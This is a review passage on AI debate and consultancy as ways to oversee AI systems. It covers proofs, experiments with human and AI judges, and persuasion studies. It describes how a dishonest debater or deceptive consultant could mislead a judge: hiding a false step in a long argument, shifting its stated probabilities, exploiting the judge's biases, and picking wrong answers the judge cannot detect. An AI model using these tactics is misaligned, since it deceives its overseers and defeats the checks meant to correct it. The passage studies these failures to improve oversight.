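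Bob needs to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because the subclaims are related. If ten subclaims were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true about 35% of the time, which would contradict his estimate of zero for the main claim.

### Why the argument must be stable

A dishonest Bob could give the same 90% probability to each of the ten subclaims when all ten are true. He would then be completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice could win very little by challenging one. With a hundred subclaims, he would be only one point off on each.

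Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to have a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the combined answer with probability at most ρε. If all *q* subclaims must be true, ρ is *q*. Arguments from many independent pieces of evidence can have a smaller ρ. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, critics must overturn a quarter of those studies before they stop being a majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. To be completely wrong about the majority, Bob would have to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about at least one study.

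The protocol sets *r* to 1/ρ, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, Alice's initial reward is at most 1/64, and the weights on the later rewards are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Even if Bob misleads the scoring for a while, an honest Alice can recover her losses when he has to be consistent with human judgement.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of levels below the original claim. If she answers wrongly, even with an unstable argument, some Bob who uses moderately more computation than Alice can hold her average reward across questions to

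(her accuracy)/ρ^(*d* + 1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can reduce with more computation. In the example with weights up to 1, a reliable Alice can earn 1/64, whereas one who is right on only 60% of questions can earn little more than 60% of that. Training should therefore reward her for being right.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. It constructs his strategy using the correct answers, which could take exponential computation to obtain, so training would have to find a similar strategy without them. The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantee covers average reward over many questions, not the verdict on each one.

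Some correct arguments will also lose. A mathematical proof is one example, since a single false step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and saving this kind of debate for uncertain evidence. An earlier version of their paper defined the stability condition using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

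### Random checks and their limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those on which the conclusion depends most, and the process repeats on that subclaim until the debate reaches a single claim that a human can judge.

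Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a method. If most of the 99 do not support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of the 66 at random will reveal an error about a quarter of the time. If she claims only 50, one mistake could reverse the majority, and Bob can win by pointing this out, whether or not the papers are sound.

With three levels of such majorities, one run catches a false answer at least one time in 64. About 190 runs reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, even though the full argument has almost a million basic claims. This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Each debater's best strategy is to follow the protocol honestly, whatever the other does. Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which of them are false.

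Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do better, which shows how serious obfuscation is. To be right 95% of the time, a judge needs at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* human judgements, even with an honest Bob to help. If ten subclaims must all be true at each of six levels, that is 900,000 judgements, so debate saves almost no work compared with checking the entire argument. The proof treats human judgement as a black box that anyone can consult but nobody can analyse. The researchers leave open whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's own ability to solve the problems.

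### What the proofs leave to the judge

In these theorems, human judgement is the standard of truth for the simplest claims, so a mistake that people make consistently counts as the right answer. Debating well may then mean finding claims that people misjudge.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests whether style can sway human judges. Researchers wrote AI debates about detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. They made the speeches longer, added jargon or logical fallacies, or repeated an early framing of the case. Among 369 participants, these changes shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong (p = 0.002). The four techniques had estimated effects of about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

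This may overstate the effect in a live debate. The researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not attack the new fallacies or jargon. They also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. Still, techniques that work equally well for either side give an honest debater no advantage.

AI judges can also miss an error that a debater has pointed out. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic questions in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer, and found that the judge had made a logical mistake in 11 of them. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, so the flaw was not hidden in those cases.

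A debater can mislead the judge even while winning with a correct answer. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who truthfully argues that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. To partly address the small shifts in reported probabilities described earlier, they propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out but a constant shift does not, so over 100 rounds the judge can use a tolerance one tenth as large as for a single round. This requires the judge to check more of the debate, and it only addresses persistent shifts, not every misleading choice of true evidence.

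### Why the story experiments reveal little obfuscation

Michael and colleagues saw little sign of this problem in their debates about QuALITY stories. Of the 24 debates that ended in a wrong verdict, they labelled only one as hard for an attentive judge to follow. The omissions and oversights described earlier were more common, both in these debates and in those run by Khan and colleagues.

The task may explain this. A false claim about a story usually conflicts with a particular passage, and both debaters can search the whole text. The honest debater can settle the point by finding that passage and quoting it. The limit of 750 characters per turn also left little room for a chain of uncertain steps. In a physics argument, the honest debater may have no passage to quote and may have to solve a new problem to show which step is false.

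That obfuscation was rare in these experiments is therefore only weak evidence about how common it would be in longer technical arguments. The debaters may also have had no reason to try it, since they could more easily mislead a judge who cannot see the story by leaving out a passage or misrepresenting what it means.

### Does more skill still favour the honest side?

Claim (b), that more skilled debaters raise judge accuracy, assumes that skill helps the honest side find errors more than it helps the dishonest side hide them. This assumption can fail. In a simple invented example, each level of Alice's argument doubles the number of basic claims, exactly one of which is false. Bob can check 1,000 claims and has no information about where the error is. With 20 levels there are about a million claims, so he finds the error about 0.1% of the time.

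Now suppose both debaters improve. Bob can check 10,000 claims, ten times as many as before, and Alice can sustain an argument with 24 levels instead of 20. Her argument then contains almost 17 million claims, so Bob's chance of finding the error falls to 0.06%.

However, if Alice's conclusion could be false only when a quarter of the basic claims were false, ten random checks would expose her 94% of the time, regardless of the argument's length. Greater skill could also help Bob decide where to look, which the model rules out. For example, a better physicist may recognise a faulty step that a weaker physicist would miss.

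Claim (b) is therefore most plausible when the honest debater can locate errors or the conclusion rests on robust evidence, and least plausible when one hidden mistake can overturn a long argument and greater skill makes such arguments easier to write than to check. The story experiments mostly test the favourable case. A harder test would use technical questions like those of Barnes and Christiano, with both debaters trained to win, and would measure both how often the judge is right and how often the honest debater can identify the false step.

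## Does consultancy's disadvantage depend on how the comparison is set up?

People who question an AI system rarely face the even odds of assigned consultancy, because a model that picks its own answer is usually right on questions it can handle. If a consultant is right in a share *q* of sessions, judge accuracy is

*qh* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*),

where *h* and *w* are again its success rates with right and wrong answers. The human consultants of 2023 had rates of about 88% and 40%, which give 74% when *q* is one half. If *q* were 90% and the rates stayed the same, accuracy would be 85%, slightly above the 84% that human debate achieved. But a judge who accepted every answer without listening would score 90%, so a high figure does not show that the questioning helped.

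### Letting the consultant choose

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy artificially weak, and that researchers should compare debate with open consultancy instead. In open consultancy, developers train the consultant to choose an answer and defend it, and reward it according to the judge's confidence in that answer. After training, they use the consultant's choice as the final answer without asking the judge. The consultant may be deceptive, but the reward pushes it towards whichever answer is easier to defend.

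Suppose, with invented numbers, that on every question a right answer convinces the judge 55% of the time and a wrong one 45%. In assigned consultancy, the judge is right 55% of the time. In open consultancy, a consultant trained to win learns to choose the right answer every time, because it is slightly more likely to convince the judge.

Open consultancy could beat debate for the same reason. Suppose the right case is stronger on average, but only by a fifth of the standard deviation of the judge's error in rating each case. A judge who compares the two cases picks the right one about 56% of the time. A consultant who cannot predict those errors still does best by choosing the right answer on every question. Roger calls the model's assumptions somewhat unrealistic, since one of them is that an argument is just as convincing when presented alongside an opposing argument.

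An open consultant can also reason before committing to an answer. If a question needs a long calculation, an open consultant can do it first and then defend the result, while a debater with an assigned answer has little reason to calculate honestly, since the result may contradict that answer. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with training, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

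In the comments on the post, a researcher who had run debate experiments defended the even split. They wanted to measure how much a judge learns from each procedure, and that learning is harder to detect when the judge can score 90% by deferring. They added that debate training can also let the model choose its answer, so these benefits are not specific to consultancy. Roger agreed.

Another commenter doubted that the truth is easier to defend when there is no opponent. A non-expert who hears only one side might find a proof that √3 is rational as plausible as a proof that it is irrational. If the rates in the example are swapped, so that wrong answers convince the judge 55% of the time, accuracy in assigned consultancy drops to 45%, and a trained open consultant chooses the wrong answer every time.

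When both answers are equally easy to defend, a capable, deceptive consultant loses no reward by choosing the wrong one, so it can do this whenever it wishes and training will not correct it. In assigned consultancy, the coin toss still makes it defend the right answer half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the judge could not tell the right answer from the wrong one should decide at random instead of consulting an AI. This is true, but the person asking will often not know which questions are like this.

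### When advocates defended their own answers

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate without training their advocates. They reused the sessions with assigned answers, keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer was the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. In the debates, they labelled the debater with that answer as the protagonist. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images.

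Judges agreed with the advocate at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. On the hidden-text tasks, this made them more accurate in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and the weaker judges did better in consultancy.

Debate had the advantage when the advocate had chosen wrongly. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong, so they accepted most of its wrong choices. In open debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected right choices somewhat more often.

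An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that in open consultancy, judges accept the advocate's choice 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, and that in open debate these rates are 85% and 50%. Judges are then more accurate in open consultancy if the advocate is right more than 80% of the time, and more accurate in open debate if the advocate is right less often. Debate gives the better training signal in either case, because being right raises the advocate's chance of acceptance by 35 percentage points in debate and only five in consultancy.

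This experiment does not test a deceptive consultant. Kenton and colleagues selected the sessions afterwards, so the consultant could not choose its answer based on what the judge was likely to believe, and its wrong choices were mistakes. The researchers suspect that it made these mistakes on harder questions, which would explain why judges caught fewer of them than of the wrong answers in assigned consultancy. In the later coding and logic experiments, debate beat open consultancy for three of the five pairs of models.

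### Two cases without a debate

In a debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer and the advocates can respond to each other. Double consultancy separates the effects of these two differences by giving the judge both cases without any exchange between the advocates. If judges are more accurate with double consultancy than with single consultancy, hearing the second case helps. If they are more accurate still with debate, the exchange also helps.

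The second case helps only if the judge compares the strength of the two. Imagine a judge who decides separately whether each consultant was convincing, picks the convincing one if there is only one, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the two decisions are independent, accuracy is

*h*(1 − *w*) + ½[*hw* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *w*)] = ½ + (*h* − *w*)/2,

which is the accuracy of single consultancy with an even split.

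A standard model from perception research can roughly estimate how much comparing two cases could improve a judge's accuracy. In this model, the apparent strength of a case varies normally, with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and the judge accepts a lone case if it seems strong enough. The human consultants succeeded 88% of the time when arguing for right answers and 40% when arguing for wrong ones, which implies that right cases seem stronger by 1.43 standard deviations on average. A judge who sees one case of each kind and picks the one that seems stronger would be right 84% of the time.

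In 2023, judges of human debates also reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for human consultancy. The exact match is partly luck, since the samples were small and the model is crude. Still, the match means that hearing both sides could account for the whole difference, even if the rebuttals added nothing.

Some experiments also support this. Arnesen and colleagues, who introduced double consultancy, found it the strongest of their baselines. Jiang and colleagues found that judges did better with two independently written cases than with a debate.

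*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with 192 people, who knew that the AI model advising them was usually but not always right. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right for exactly three. Everyone could question the model freely, but half first read its arguments for both answers.

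Participants who did not see the paired arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's answers. Those who saw them were right 73% of the time, and the difference between the groups was not significant. As in open debate, a case for the other side helped most when the advocate was wrong, and it improved accuracy on those questions, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Overall, the probabilities participants stated were slightly less accurate in the group that read both arguments.

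### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a procedure in which an AI model chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of grade-school mathematics questions, so this procedure would be very accurate without any oversight.

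They propose to measure the advantage of telling the truth, which they call the agent score difference:

log *p*₁ − log *p*₀.

Here *p*₁ is the probability the judge gives to the advocate's answer when that answer is true, and *p*₀ is the probability when it is false. A judge who always believes the advocate gives 1 in both cases, so the score is zero. If the judge gives 0.8 when the answer is true and 0.6 when it is false, the score is 0.29.

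This measure does not depend on how often the advocate lies, so it can compare assigned consultancy with procedures in which the advocate chooses, and even with a judge who has no advocate. Using this measure makes less difference to the comparison between debate and assigned consultancy. With the numbers above and an even split, the judge in assigned consultancy gives the right answer an average probability of 60%. A debate in which the judge also gives the right answer 60% scores log 0.6 − log 0.4, or 0.41, so debate does better on this measure even though the average probability is the same.

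That difference comes from the logarithm. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on squared errors in their own experiment. The formula they print for it simplifies to 2(*p*₁ − *p*₀), which gives both procedures in the example a score of 0.4. With an even split, this formula always ranks debate and consultancy in the same order as the judge's average probability for the right answer does.

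In the experiment, five advocates argued for answers to 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some advocates had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than both a judge with no advocate and a procedure in which the judge read a single argument and asked no questions. The researchers suspect that conversation made this judge easier to manipulate.

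In debate, scores were higher when advocates were more persuasive, as claim (b) predicts. In consultancy, scores showed no clear relation to persuasiveness, whereas claim (c) predicts a decline. In the single-argument procedure, which also has a lone advocate, scores rose with persuasiveness. The experiment was small and used only one judge, but its results do not support the idea that a more skilled lone advocate always harms the judge's performance.

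### Judges with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o argued about COVID-19 before 34 judges with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Overall, judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the difference was much larger among mainstream judges than among sceptics.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
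|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

For the sceptics, the 4.7-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Consultancy did not harm them on average, so its disadvantage in this experiment depended on who was judging.

The published breakdown of the sessions implies that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of sessions where the consultant was right and 63% of sessions where the consultant was wrong. When the consultant was right, mainstream judges and sceptics agreed about equally often (86% and 82%). When the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges agreed 71% of the time and sceptics only 53%. The sceptics did better in consultancy mainly because they resisted more of the false arguments.

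Human judges assessed only COVID-19 claims, while AI judges also assessed claims about climate. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such a persona. That difference is almost as large as the one between debate and consultancy for human judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used a much newer advocate, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics, such as mirror-image molecules and photographs of black holes. Each person judged one session. People became more accurate after debate but not after consultancy.

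This contrast is weaker evidence for debate over consultancy than it appears. The debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, ten points below the consultancy group, and a group that starts below 50% on questions with two possible answers can improve just by becoming unsure and guessing again. Final accuracy differed by 8.9 points. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give that difference a standard error of about 7.6 points, so chance could explain it. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant and the consultancy group's change was not, but this does not establish a difference between the groups.

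With AI judges, the results depended more on the judge than on the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both debate and consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. The other AI judges judged only debates. GPT-5.2 improved, GPT-4o and two Gemini models did not change significantly, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true or a false belief about each topic before it judged. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% after debate and fell from 92% to 75% after consultancy. With a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate and rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. Debate moved the model's answers closer to its initial belief, whether true or false, while a lone consultant could move them away from it.

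The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. Their AI judges probably knew most of the relevant facts from training. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the AI judges had never seen the stories they were asked about, which may be why they gained so much from debate.

### How persuasive are current systems?

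Both experiments limited what the AI advocate could do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows why such limits matter. In its first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI system. As in consultancy, nobody argued the other side.

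Persuasion was measured against a chat about an unrelated subject. On average, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI systems shifted them by about 12.9. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later practised against the AI system that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. They then reached 9.7 points, still about four points behind the AI.

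The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the elite debaters. An AI system limited to the length and speed of human replies did no better than the coached debaters.

Most debate experiments impose word limits, partly to keep the judge's task manageable. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was limited to 100 words per turn in its debates. If AI systems persuade largely through length, these limits may make a lone consultant look less dangerous than it would be without them. Without limits, an opponent could respond at the same length, but the judge would then have twice as much to read.

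The experiment shows that AI systems can now change opinions on policy questions more than expert humans do, but greater persuasiveness does not in itself mean more mistakes. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment could not test whether greater persuasiveness helps AI systems more when they are wrong.

### Why the studies do not add up to a trend

The table lists, in order, the experiments in which people judged both debate and assigned consultancy. Reading the effect of skill from that order could be misleading.

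| Experiment | Advocate | Consultancy | Debate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | −2 |
| Michael and colleagues | Humans | 74% | 84% | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 78% | 88% | +10 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% | +9 |

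Judge accuracy in consultancy falls with each newer AI advocate, as expected under claim (c). But accuracy in debate also falls sharply after GPT-4-Turbo, which would count against claim (b) if the advocates' skill were the cause.

A simpler explanation is that the tasks differed. In the first three rows, judges started without an opinion and could rely on verified quotations from a story that contained the answer. In the last two, many judges started with a false belief, and the two sides had no single text they could quote to settle the question. The judges' experience, the word limits and the number of rounds also differed. Harder questions alone could lower accuracy in both procedures.

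The difference between debate and consultancy is a fairer comparison, because both figures in a row come from the same kind of question and judge. If claims (b) and (c) are both true, this difference should grow with skill, but it stays at about ten points from GPT-4-Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5. That isn't good evidence against the claims either, because the last difference is too imprecise to rule out a large increase or no increase, and a change of task could hide a real effect of skill. For instance, if neither side has evidence that the judge can check, even an excellent honest debater may gain little from being right.

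Newer models differ from older ones in knowledge, honesty training, willingness to defend a falsehood and persuasiveness. Only experiments that vary the advocates' skill while keeping the questions, judges and limits the same can separate these influences. Khan and colleagues ran such experiments only with AI judges.
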